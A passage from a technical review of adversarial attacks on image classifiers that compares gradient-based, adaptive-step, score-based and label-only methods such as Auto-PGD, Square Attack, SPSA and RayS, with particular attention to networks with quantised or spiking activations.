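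The adversarially trained networks in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests may also be less robust than measured. Gupta and Ajanthan also tried an attack that starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves back towards the original. It left the full-precision ResNet-18 with 48.43% accuracy, against 47.17% for scaled PGD. Because the two attacks approach from different sides, their similar results are some evidence that the true accuracy is not much lower. But both follow gradients, so they could miss the same isolated pockets of adversarial examples.

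There is direct evidence that even the best measurements of spiking networks' robustness are still too high. Wang and colleagues found that attack success rates kept rising slightly even after 1,000 steps. They also raised success on the standard CIFAR-10 network from 88.44% to 89.30% by giving more weight to the variation in each unit's potential, but left the explanation to future work. In Schmolli and colleagues' test, accuracy was 34.29% under the best single surrogate and 27.8% under the whole set, so for some images only the less successful surrogates found adversarial examples. When all 19 surrogates fail on an image, the attacker still cannot tell whether another would have worked.

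## The case for adapting the step and going back

Even an accurate gradient doesn't determine how far the attacker should move. PGD fixes the step size before the run begins and never changes it, although every step produces a new loss to compare with the last one. Croce and Hein give two reasons why PGD overestimates robustness, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their remedy for the fixed step size needs little extra computation. It tracks the loss, shortens the step when progress stalls, and goes back to the best point so far.

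### Backtracking line search

The idea comes from backtracking line search, a standard tool of numerical optimisation. The algorithm picks a direction $d$, tries a long step, and keeps multiplying the step by a factor $\rho$ until the new point passes a test. *Adaptive Backtracking Line Search* (Cavalcanti, Lessard and Wilson, 2024) finds no standard choice of $\rho$ and cites textbooks that recommend values from 0.1 to 0.8.

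The most common test is the Armijo condition. For an attacker at a point $z$ who wants to lower the margin $m$, it accepts a step of size $\alpha$ if

$$m(z + \alpha d) \le m(z) + a\,\alpha\,\nabla m(z) \cdot d$$

The product $\nabla m(z) \cdot d$ is the slope of the margin along $d$, which is negative if $d$ is a descent direction. Multiplying it by $\alpha$ gives a linear estimate of the change in the margin, and a step passes the test if the margin falls by at least a fraction $a$ of the estimated decrease. In *Approximately Exact Line Search*, Fridovich-Keil and Recht (2020) set $a$ to $10^{-4}$ in their experiments, so almost any decrease passes.

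Suppose the margin along $d$ is $3 - 2\alpha + \alpha^2$ and the first trial step is 4. The margin there is 11, so the search halves the step to 2. The margin is then 3, the same as at the start, so the search halves the step again. At 1 the margin falls to 2, and the search accepts the step.

Backtracking is certain to end if the margin is smooth and $d$ is a descent direction. Smooth here means that some constant $K$ limits how far the margin can rise above its straight-line prediction:

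$$m(z + \alpha d) \le m(z) + \alpha\,\nabla m(z) \cdot d + \frac{K}{2}\alpha^2 \|d\|^2$$

PGD moves each of the $n$ pixel values by the same amount, so $d$ is minus the sign of the gradient. If no entry of the gradient is zero, the slope along $d$ is $-\|\nabla m(z)\|_1$ and $\|d\|^2 = n$. Ignoring the clipping at the edge of the allowed region, every step passes the test if

$$\alpha \le \frac{2(1-a)}{K} \cdot \frac{\|\nabla m(z)\|_1}{n}$$

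The last factor is the average size of the gradient's entries. Repeated halving eventually brings the step below this limit, and leaves it at least half as long as the limit unless the first trial was already shorter. Cavalcanti and colleagues give the general version of this guarantee, which also requires that the direction not be nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

### Jumps, plateaus and surrogate gradients

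Rounded activations violate both assumptions. At a jump, no finite $K$ satisfies the smoothness condition. For example, a margin might fall with slope -1 but jump up by 2 at a distance of 0.01. Steps shorter than 0.01 or longer than about 2 then pass the test, and those in between fail. A search that starts with a trial step of 1 halves it seven times and moves by 0.0078. Its later steps get closer to the jump without crossing it, whereas a first trial step of 3 would have passed immediately.

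Cavalcanti and colleagues point out that on any nonconvex problem, a step may pass the test when a shorter one fails. The worse a step fails, the more their refinement shortens it. In this example, with $\rho = 1/2$, it would divide the first trial step by four instead of two, and so move away from the jump even faster.

On a plateau, only a surrogate gradient gives a direction, and no point on the plateau provides the small decrease that the test requires. If the margin drops at a distance of 3 and the search starts with a step of 2, it then tries 1, 0.5 and so on, moving away from the edge it needs to cross.

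A surrogate can also give a direction that raises the margin. PGD would take that step, but the test rejects it. The test can't provide a better direction, though, so the attack stays where it is.

Fridovich-Keil and Recht expect the Armijo condition to work poorly when the gradient is noisy, because the condition uses the gradient. Their line search chooses the step using only values of the objective. It lengthens or shortens the trial step by a constant factor while the objective keeps falling, and stops when the middle of three trial steps gives the lowest value. That step is near the lowest point only if the objective has a single minimum along the line. A margin can have several, and the search may then settle in a shallow one where the network is still correct.

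### Auto-PGD step by step

A full line search also needs extra evaluations at every step. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, avoids them by measuring progress only at a few checkpoints. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD. The attacker chooses the number of iterations, and fixed rules set everything else.

The step size $\alpha$ starts at twice the bound, $2\epsilon$, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of the allowed region to the other. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move:

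$$u^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(g(x^k), c))\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(u^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The second term is momentum. With a bound of 8, the first step has no momentum and raises a pixel by 8 to the upper edge. If the gradient's sign then reverses, PGD with the same step size would move the pixel to -8. Auto-PGD moves it to $8 - 12 + 2 = -2$, so the pixel also takes values between the edges.

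With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of them. The long first period lets the attack explore the region, and the shorter later ones let it refine what it has found. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

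Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss, or the first condition halves the step size. The second condition catches runs that cycle without making progress, since three small rises and one large fall would satisfy the 75% rule. Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. A step that starts at 16/255 and is halved at all eight checkpoints ends at 0.0625/255.

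Neither condition uses the predicted slope, so a surrogate of the wrong size can't distort them. Plateaus remain a problem. Only a strict rise in the loss counts as success, so a move that stays on a plateau counts as a failure, and enough failures halve the step size, which makes the next move less likely to reach the edge. In a network with thousands of rounded units, a long step will probably change at least some of them, so plateaus should matter mostly late in the run, when steps are shorter.

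### Adaptive steps against fixed ones

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used fixed steps of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ or $2\epsilon$, with or without momentum. They tested the attacks on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using 100 iterations and five restarts for each attack. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the most consistently successful fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$.

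| Loss | Fixed step | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Score difference | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Auto-PGD's average advantage is between 0.8 and 1.9 points, but its main benefit is that the user doesn't have to guess the step size. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD without momentum left 17.04% accuracy with a step of $\epsilon/10$ and 4.39% with $2\epsilon$. On another, the smaller step left 1.89% and the larger one 9.67%. Auto-PGD left 4.48% on the first network and 1.90% on the second, close to the result of the better step in both cases.

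Changing the loss made more difference than adapting the step. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), in the last row of the table, is Croce and Hein's own remedy for saturation:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_c - \max_{k \neq c} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 120 and the next two score 0 and -40, the loss is $-120/160 = -0.75$, and multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the loss. Adapting the step does not help against saturation. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD and all six fixed versions each left 78.94% accuracy when they used cross-entropy, but Auto-PGD left about 40% when it used the score difference.

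The networks on which Auto-PGD lost were mostly those where the very large fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best, which Croce and Hein see as a sign of gradient masking. In one of the worst cases, a network with a reported accuracy of 68.7%, cross-entropy attacks left an accuracy of 71.42% with a fixed step of $\epsilon/4$, 69.36% with Auto-PGD and 62.52% with a fixed step of $2\epsilon$. Auto-PGD with DLR left 49.40%, and a version that targeted nine wrong classes in turn left 37.54%. Adapting the step lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with $\epsilon/4$, and changing the loss and targeting specific classes lowered it by about another 32.

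*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader reason for caution. The researchers treated the parts of known attacks, including Auto-PGD's way of moving, as interchangeable and recombined them into 576 attacks. Across seven datasets, how much each part helped depended on the data, whether the network had adversarial training, the limits set for the attacker, and the other parts of the attack.

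### Why AutoAttack includes a search without gradients

The k-winners-take-all network is the closest in the comparison to a heavily quantised one, because its output jumps. Auto-PGD beat every fixed-step version on it with all three losses. But its best result, 31.27%, was only about 2 points lower than the best fixed-step result, and far above the 8.0% that Square Attack reached in its longest test.

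Croce and Hein give this network as their example of where Auto-PGD fails. The classifier is discontinuous, so gradients are generally of little help, and Auto-PGD overestimates the network's robustness with both of the losses they chose. They therefore value having Square Attack alongside the gradient methods in AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. For each attack, the last column below gives the largest gap, on any network in their main comparison, between the accuracy it left and the accuracy left by the best of the four.

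| Attack | Effort per image | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps | 12 points |
| FAB, aimed at nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses a linear approximation of the decision boundary. FAB and the targeted Auto-PGD both had their largest gaps on the k-winners-take-all network. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 71.43% accuracy on a network that the targeted Auto-PGD reduced to 0.53%. A search without gradients is a useful addition to an adaptive gradient attack but a poor replacement for it.

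### Undoing changes after the attack succeeds

An attacker can also go back after a success, to remove changes that the adversarial image doesn't need. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, published a method of this kind in August 2026. It uses only the network's output probabilities, and it first grows a perturbation $\delta$ and then shrinks it. Both phases try to keep the change small, and the growth phase compares perturbations by the value

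$$-\log p_c(x + \delta) - \lambda \|\delta\|_2^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the true class and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes.

The growth phase starts from the original image. It picks one pixel value at random, raises it by a fixed amount, and keeps the change if the objective has not fallen. It repeats this until the network misclassifies the image. The shrinking phase then takes the changed values one at a time and, holding the others fixed, runs a binary search between zero and the current change for the smallest change that keeps the image misclassified.

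The plateaus and missing gradients of a quantised network don't affect the binary search, which only checks whether the label is wrong. The growth phase can move across plateaus only without the penalty, because it accepts changes that leave the objective the same. If $\lambda$ is positive, raising a value on a plateau leaves $p_c$ unchanged but increases the penalty, so the method rejects the change. The growth phase also never lowers a pixel value, so it misses any adversarial image that requires darkening.

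Zarzecki and Arabas tested the method on two ordinary image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, with many random seeds per image (the paper gives both 100 and 1,000). They don't report how often it succeeded, because their aim was to find out whether the attack problem has many local optima. For many images, different seeds led to perturbations of different sizes with different objective values. They concluded that the problem does have many local optima and that attackers need global search methods.

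However, different endpoints are weak evidence for separate pockets. If a network errs whenever the changes to two pixels add up to more than 10, the adversarial set is a single connected region, and the smallest whole-number changes by the squared penalty are 5 and 6. Yet one run could end with changes of 8 and 3 and another with 4 and 7, because the method reduces one value at a time and reducing either change alone would restore the correct label.

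Binary search has a more serious weakness where pockets do exist, because it assumes a single boundary along the line, with the network correct below it and wrong above it. Suppose the network errs when a pixel's change is 3 or 4 or from 9 to 12, and the current change is 12. The search tries 6, finds the label correct and discards everything below 7. It ends at 9 and never tests 3. The image it returns is still adversarial, since the search keeps only changes it has tested, but the change is three times as large as necessary.

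The published pseudocode also rounds the midpoint down to a whole number. That suits pixel values from 0 to 255, but the paper scales its images to between 0 and 1. On that scale, rounding turns almost every midpoint into zero, so the search would only check whether it can remove each change entirely.

Even a correct version would help little under the $\ell_\infty$ bounds that most evaluations use. These bounds limit only the largest single change, so shrinking the changes to 3,071 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values doesn't help if the remaining change stays at the maximum. With whole-number changes of up to 8, each search takes at most four queries, so an image in which every value has changed takes up to about 12,000. The method is more useful when the attacker wants to alter few pixels or keep the total change small.

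### Pockets near the path and far from it

Shortening the step and returning to the best point found so far help when the attack is moving in the right direction and the pocket of adversarial inputs is narrow, as in the one-dimensional example. Auto-PGD's results on ordinary networks are good evidence that adapting the step adds almost no computation and usually helps the attack find somewhat more adversarial examples.

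The evidence on networks with discrete weights or activations is less favourable to the idea that the fixed step causes most failures. Gupta and Ajanthan could not reduce their weight-binarised ResNet-18 to zero accuracy with any fixed step size, but they did in one run after rescaling the scores. They didn't vary the step during a run, so the test is incomplete. On spiking networks, Wang and colleagues' new surrogate made a clear difference even though the attack already adapted its step.

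If the pocket of adversarial inputs lies far from the path, going back to the best point can hurt the attack. That point may be in a region with no adversarial inputs, and each halving of the step size keeps the rest of the run closer to it. Auto-PGD's large early steps reduce this risk, although a single run still explores along one path. Croce and Hein cite the success of random restarts in PGD as a reason for exploring widely at first.

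Restarts give an attack new paths but can require a lot of computation. If 1% of starting points lead to an adversarial input, five restarts have about a 5% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 restarts, or 30,000 gradient steps per image at 100 steps per restart.

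## The case for searching by outputs alone

An attacker can also work without derivatives, real or surrogate, by submitting altered images, reading the network's outputs and keeping the changes that help. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) argue that gradient masking does not affect such a search because the search does not use local gradient information.

However, several output-only attacks use the outputs to estimate a slope. On a plateau, this estimate is zero, like the true derivative, if it is taken over too short a distance.

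### Three ways to estimate a slope

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) measures the slope one pixel value at a time. With $e_i$ for a change of 1 in value $i$ alone, the estimate for the margin $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. ZOO uses the estimate in a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that replaces scores with log-probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores, so an attacker who sees only probabilities can still calculate the margin.

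Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the values at once. It draws $n$ vectors $v_j$ whose entries are +1 or -1 at random and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{m(x + h v_j) - m(x - h v_j)}{2h}\, v_j$$

Attacks based on natural evolution strategies (NES) draw Gaussian vectors $u_j$ instead. One common form is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{m(x + h u_j) - m(x)}{h}\, u_j$$

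This estimate does not aim at the gradient of the margin itself. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, reproduce the standard proof that on average it equals the gradient of a blurred margin,

$$m_h(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[m(x + h u)\right]$$

The blurred margin has a slope even where the real one is flat. If the margin drops by $J$ at a distance $D$ in one dimension, the slope of the blurred version is

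$$-\frac{J}{h}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{D}{h}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This slope is steepest when the width $h$ equals the distance $D$, and it all but vanishes when $h$ is several times smaller.

In the one-dimensional example with two pockets, the width even determines which way the attacker goes from 0:

| Width $h$ | Slope of the blurred margin at 0 | Samples that fall beyond the first edge on the right |
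|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | -0.0005 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 | -0.30 | about 1 in 6 |
| 4 | +0.08 | about 2 in 5 |

A width of 0.25 gives an estimate of exactly zero in almost any practical run. With a width of 1, the attacker moves right, towards the nearer pocket, but with a width of 4 the attacker moves left, because the blur mixes in the high margin beyond 3 and the pocket on the far side. Both directions lead to a pocket, but an attacker who keeps sampling at width 4 cannot make out a pocket of width 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues chose a width equal to the whole bound when they broke k-winners-take-all.

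### ZOO and SPSA on quantised networks

Bernhard and colleagues ran both kinds of estimate on 1,000 test images. They compared SPSA with an iterative gradient attack that uses the straight-through estimator and works like PGD without a random start. Both attacks had a bound of 0.03. They compared ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's attack because both look for a small change without a fixed limit. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under attack at each stated precision of weights and activations.

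| Precision | No attack | Iterative gradient | SPSA | Carlini and Wagner | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 79% | 66% | 16% | 11% | 56% |
| 2 bits | 87% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
| 4 bits | 88% | 6% | 0% | 5% | 73% |
| 32 bits | 89% | 7% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

ZOO fooled the full-precision network on every image but hardly affected the two-bit one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under ZOO stayed between 82% and 94% at every precision from one to four bits. When only the weights were quantised, accuracy fell to 0% on both datasets, so the rounded activations must have caused ZOO's failures.

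Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the rounding of activations. A small change to one pixel value usually leaves a rounded activation at the same level, so both queries return the same output and the estimated slope is zero. Occasionally the activation crosses to the next level and the output jumps. A jump of 0.5 gives an estimated slope of 250 if $h$ is 0.001, but 25 if $h$ is 0.01. ZOO's estimates are therefore mostly zeros, with a few very large values whose size depends on an arbitrary choice of $h$.

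They suggest that SPSA copes better because it suits noisy functions. A simpler reason is that it moves each unit's input further. For example, a unit might add 27 pixel values, from a 3 by 3 patch in three colours, with weights of +1 or -1. Changing one value by $h$ moves the unit's input by $h$, while changing all 27 by $h$ with random signs typically moves it by $\sqrt{27}\,h$, or about $5.2h$. Units in deeper layers depend on many more pixels. The SPSA runs also used a fairly large width of 0.01, a third of the bound.

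The result for the fully binarised network is the best evidence here that outputs can guide an attack where the surrogate fails. SPSA left 16% accuracy, against 66% for the gradient attack. On SVHN the figures were 40% and 79%. But the two attacks used different losses as well as different sources of slopes. SPSA lowered the difference between scores, while the gradient attack raised the cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the same kind of surrogate with a score difference and left only 11%, although it could make larger changes. Some of SPSA's advantage may therefore come from avoiding a saturated loss, the problem that Gupta and Ajanthan fixed by rescaling the scores.

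Bernhard and colleagues also found that ZOO's few successes on quantised networks needed very small changes to the images. On the two-bit network, the changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.13, against 0.60 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that ZOO estimates the gradient better around those images. However, the two averages cover different images. ZOO lowered accuracy on that network by only about four points, so it may have succeeded only on the images that were closest to the decision boundary.

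### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack does not estimate a slope at all. It tries to lower the margin by random search, an iterative method from the 1960s that proposes a random change, evaluates the result and keeps the change only if the objective improves. The skill lies in choosing the proposals. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$, the attack runs as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts each colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
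2. It picks a square of side $a$ at a random position. For each colour channel, it adds either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to the whole square.
3. It clips the result to the allowed region and to valid pixel values, and sends the image to the network.
4. If the margin is strictly lower than the lowest so far, it keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.
5. It returns to step 2 until the network errs or the queries run out.

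The shift of $2\epsilon$ is exactly enough to move a value from one edge of the region to the other. With a bound of 8, a shift of +16 takes a value at -8 to +8, while a value already at +8 goes to 24 and is clipped back to +8. Every value therefore stays at an edge throughout the run, except in pixels close to black or white. Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict the search to the edges because successful perturbations usually lie there.

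For an image $w$ pixels wide, with a share $p$ of its pixels to change, the side $a$ of the square is $w\sqrt{p}$ rounded to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of 1. On ImageNet, $p$ starts at 0.05, and in a run of 10,000 queries the attack halves it after queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The squares therefore shrink from 50 pixels across to 3. With the same settings, squares in a CIFAR-10 image would shrink from 7 pixels across to 1 by query 2,000 and stay there. Unlike Auto-PGD, the attack shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not it is making progress.

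Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies a small filter to every patch of the image. A proposal affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole patch. If the attacker can change 36 pixels and the filters are 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2 by 18 rectangle contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that no other shape made of axis-aligned rectangles does better than the square.

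Each design choice was tested on a normally trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 0.05. Every version fooled the network on all the images, but they needed very different numbers of queries.

| Shape of the proposed change | Signs within it | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
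| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The median attack on VGG-16 took one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. On ResNet-50, Bandits, which estimates gradients from outputs, took 727 queries on average and failed to fool the network on 1.4% of the images.

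Square Attack was also effective on several networks that had resisted PGD. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. When perturbations were instead limited to a Euclidean length of 2.5, the network kept 36.0% accuracy under 100 runs of PGD but only 2.4% under one run of Square Attack, adapted to that bound. With another MNIST defence, logit squeezing, accuracy was 70.6% after one run of PGD, 5.0% after 10,000 runs, and 2.6% after one run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries. These networks compute in ordinary precision, so the results support the general claim about masked gradients but do not show that it holds for rounding.

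Searching only the edges can miss adversarial inputs between them. In the one-dimensional example, the attack would test only -8 and 8, where the margins are 3 and 4, and miss both pockets, which lie in between. Something similar happened in Andriushchenko and colleagues' own comparison on an MNIST network with a Euclidean bound of 2.5. SignHunter searched only the corners of a small cube inside that bound and left accuracy at 94.9%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

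### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. For steps proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ in a run of $T$ iterations, the bound is

$$\min_{t \le T} \mathbb{E}\|\nabla m(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma \tilde C \sqrt{T}}\left(m(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,m(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C K}{2}\right)$$

The constant $C$ limits the size of the proposals, and $\tilde C$ guarantees that they have some component along any given direction. $K$ is the same smoothness constant as in backtracking line search. As $T$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so the search comes arbitrarily close to a point where the gradient is zero.

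The proof requires a smooth objective and an attack that does not project back to an allowed region. It does not apply directly to the published attack, because squares with one sign per colour violate the condition on $\tilde C$. It does cover the version with independent signs, which needed 153 queries, compared with 73 for the published attack.

Rounded activations violate the smoothness assumption here, as they do for line search. Even if the theorem applied, it would add nothing on the plateaus between the jumps. The gradient there is already zero, so the search would meet the theorem's convergence criterion before it began, perhaps while the network still classified the image correctly. The guarantee also depends on steps that become ever smaller in longer runs, which makes plateaus harder to cross. The real attack is better suited to crossing them because it shifts values by up to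 $2\epsilon$ until the end, and its squares cannot be smaller than one pixel.

The acceptance rule can still leave the attack stuck. Suppose the margin falls only if two distant pixels both change, and changing either one alone leaves it unchanged. The strict rule rejects each single change because the margin has not fallen, and a one-pixel square cannot change both pixels at once. If the attack accepted ties, as Zarzecki and Arabas's method does when it has no penalty on size, it could keep the first change and later find the second.

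### When the attacker may change only a few pixels

To handle a constraint, random search only needs a way to propose points that satisfy it, so it adapts easily to combinatorial constraints. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it this way in *Sparse-RS*, where the attacker may change only $k$ pixels but may give them any colour. The attack keeps a set of $k$ pixels and their colours. At each step, it swaps some of them for pixels outside the set, draws new colours and keeps the swap if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels as the run goes on, much as Square Attack shrinks its squares.

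There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 pixels out of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, before any choice of colour. Even on a smooth network, a gradient gives limited help with this choice, because it predicts the effect of a slight change to each pixel, while a sparse attack replaces a few pixels completely. A more recent attack, BruSLeAttack, takes replacement colours from a fixed synthetic image and uses the results of earlier changes to decide which pixels to try next. In tests by Javeri and colleagues on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it succeeded on 79.78% of images within 1,000 queries. Attacks that change the whole image face a similar combinatorial problem when the image must lie on a grid of permitted values.

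### Searching with labels alone

Some systems return only the predicted class. RayS, which Chen and Gu introduced in 2020, turns this single piece of information into a number. It considers directions $s$ that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount, and measures how far the attacker must go in each direction before the label changes:

$$R(s) = \min\{r > 0 : x + r s \text{ is misclassified}\}, \qquad s \in \{-1, +1\}^d$$

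The attack succeeds once it finds a direction with $R(s) \le \epsilon$. It starts by raising every value and finds the distance by binary search. It then flips the signs in each half of the image in turn, then in each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps every flip that shortens the distance. One query at the current best distance is usually enough to reject a flip, because if the label is still correct there, the flip has probably not shortened the distance.

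On a network with rounded activations, the distance to the boundary can carry information that the scores lack. Suppose the label changes once the input to a neuron with rounded output has risen by 10. One direction raises this input by 4 per unit of distance, and a flip increases the rate to 5. At a distance of 1, both directions leave the neuron's output and all the scores unchanged. But the flip shortens the distance to the boundary from 2.5 to 2, which shows that it helped.

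The binary search is less reliable when the adversarial set consists of pockets. If the network in the one-dimensional example also failed everywhere beyond 20, a search between 0 and 40 would settle at 20 and miss the pocket between 2.25 and 2.75. The attacker would wrongly conclude that no adversarial input lies within 8 in that direction.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, published in January 2026, try to explain why flipping signs works. Their central idea is that it gradually recovers the signs of the true gradient, which are what FGSM uses. One theorem considers random sign vectors in $d$ dimensions. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, one of $n$ such vectors has a cosine similarity of at least $\zeta$ with the gradient if

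$$n \ge -(\ln \delta)\, e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

for some constant $C \ge 1$. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $C = 1$, a similarity of 0.1 and a 50% chance of success, the bound comes to about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ vectors. (The paper prints $1.5^{13}$, which would be fewer than 200.) The bound is loose. If no small group of pixels dominates the gradient, a normal approximation gives about 50 million. Both numbers explain why RayS flips whole segments instead of drawing directions blindly.

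Their other main theorem about RayS guarantees that the final direction agrees with the gradient's signs, as long as the search makes only small errors in picking the most influential segment at each level. The guarantee is proportional to the total size of the gradient's entries. With rounded activations that total is zero almost everywhere, so the theorem, like the convergence theorem for Square Attack, is not useful for fully quantised networks. It is also odd support for searching by outputs alone, because recovering the gradient's signs would not help the attacker on a network where the gradient misleads FGSM.

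Liu and colleagues use the analysis to design DPAttack, a faster attack than RayS. RayS begins with the same all-plus direction for every image. DPAttack instead divides the image into blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies between them, generates noise with the same pattern and uses the signs of that noise as its starting direction, all without making any queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average distance to the decision boundary along the starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. DPAttack then flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign, whereas RayS would split them. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet picture has about 11,000 runs, compared with 150,000 individual values.

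The next table compares success rates on 200 images for that ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05. ADBA is an earlier improvement on RayS that tests two flips together and so needs fewer binary searches.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At the highest limit, the median successful attack took 263 queries with RayS, 102 with ADBA and 39 with DPAttack. The averages were 522, 249 and 180. Square Attack, which uses the scores, averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same bound. Hiding the scores seems to make an attacker need two or three times as many queries on an undefended network, as far as one can compare separate experiments.

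The advantage nearly disappears on adversarially trained networks. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded on 20.5% of images and DPAttack on 21.0%, a difference of one image in 200. On ImageNet, RayS succeeded on 44.5% and DPAttack on 48.5%.

### The cost in high dimension

The oldest objection is that images have too many dimensions for blind search. It applies with full force to slope estimates. On a locally linear function, a Gaussian estimate from $n$ samples has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of roughly

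$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}}$$

With 128 samples, this is 0.2 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 for an ImageNet image. A step along the ImageNet estimate therefore achieves about 3% of what a step of the same Euclidean length along the true gradient would. SPSA has the same difficulty. Bernhard and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations with batches of 128, which took at least 12,800 queries per image.

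Square Attack and RayS need far fewer queries because they assume that neighbouring pixels should change together. This holds well enough on ordinary image classifiers that they need only tens or hundreds of queries. The assumption has no basis for inputs without a spatial layout, such as a table of customer data.

Low average query counts also come mostly from networks with no defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack 50 runs of 20,000 queries, up to a million per image, to match the best white-box attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. It left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result. Croce and Hein's comparison showed that the search remains far behind gradient attacks on some other networks.

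The number of queries also matters when someone else runs the network, because the service can look for streams of nearly identical images. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, a defence that does this, against attacks limited to 100 queries. It detected every RayS and ADBA attack and about three quarters of the DPAttack runs. When they added random noise to each direction DPAttack proposed, Blacklight detected none of the runs, and DPAttack fooled the network on 43% of the images.

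### Scores that are flat or rounded

Rounded activations can leave the scores unchanged from one query to the next, and a service can have the same effect by rounding the probabilities it reports. With two classes and three decimal places, the other class's probability shows as 0.000 whenever the true class leads by more than about 7.6 in score. Every proposal then looks the same until one narrows the lead below that.

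The flatness inside a quantised network is usually less severe than it sounds. Bernhard and colleagues' networks had 1,024 rounded units in the last hidden layer and a full-precision output layer. The scores normally change if any one of those units changes, and a proposal that shifts a whole square from one edge of the allowed region to the other will probably change some of them. SPSA's larger changes succeeded on most images for the same reason. An attacker who still sees no change can enlarge the proposals or accept ties. If the service rounds its outputs too coarsely for that, the attacker can still use the label and the distance to the boundary.

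### Defences that distort the scores

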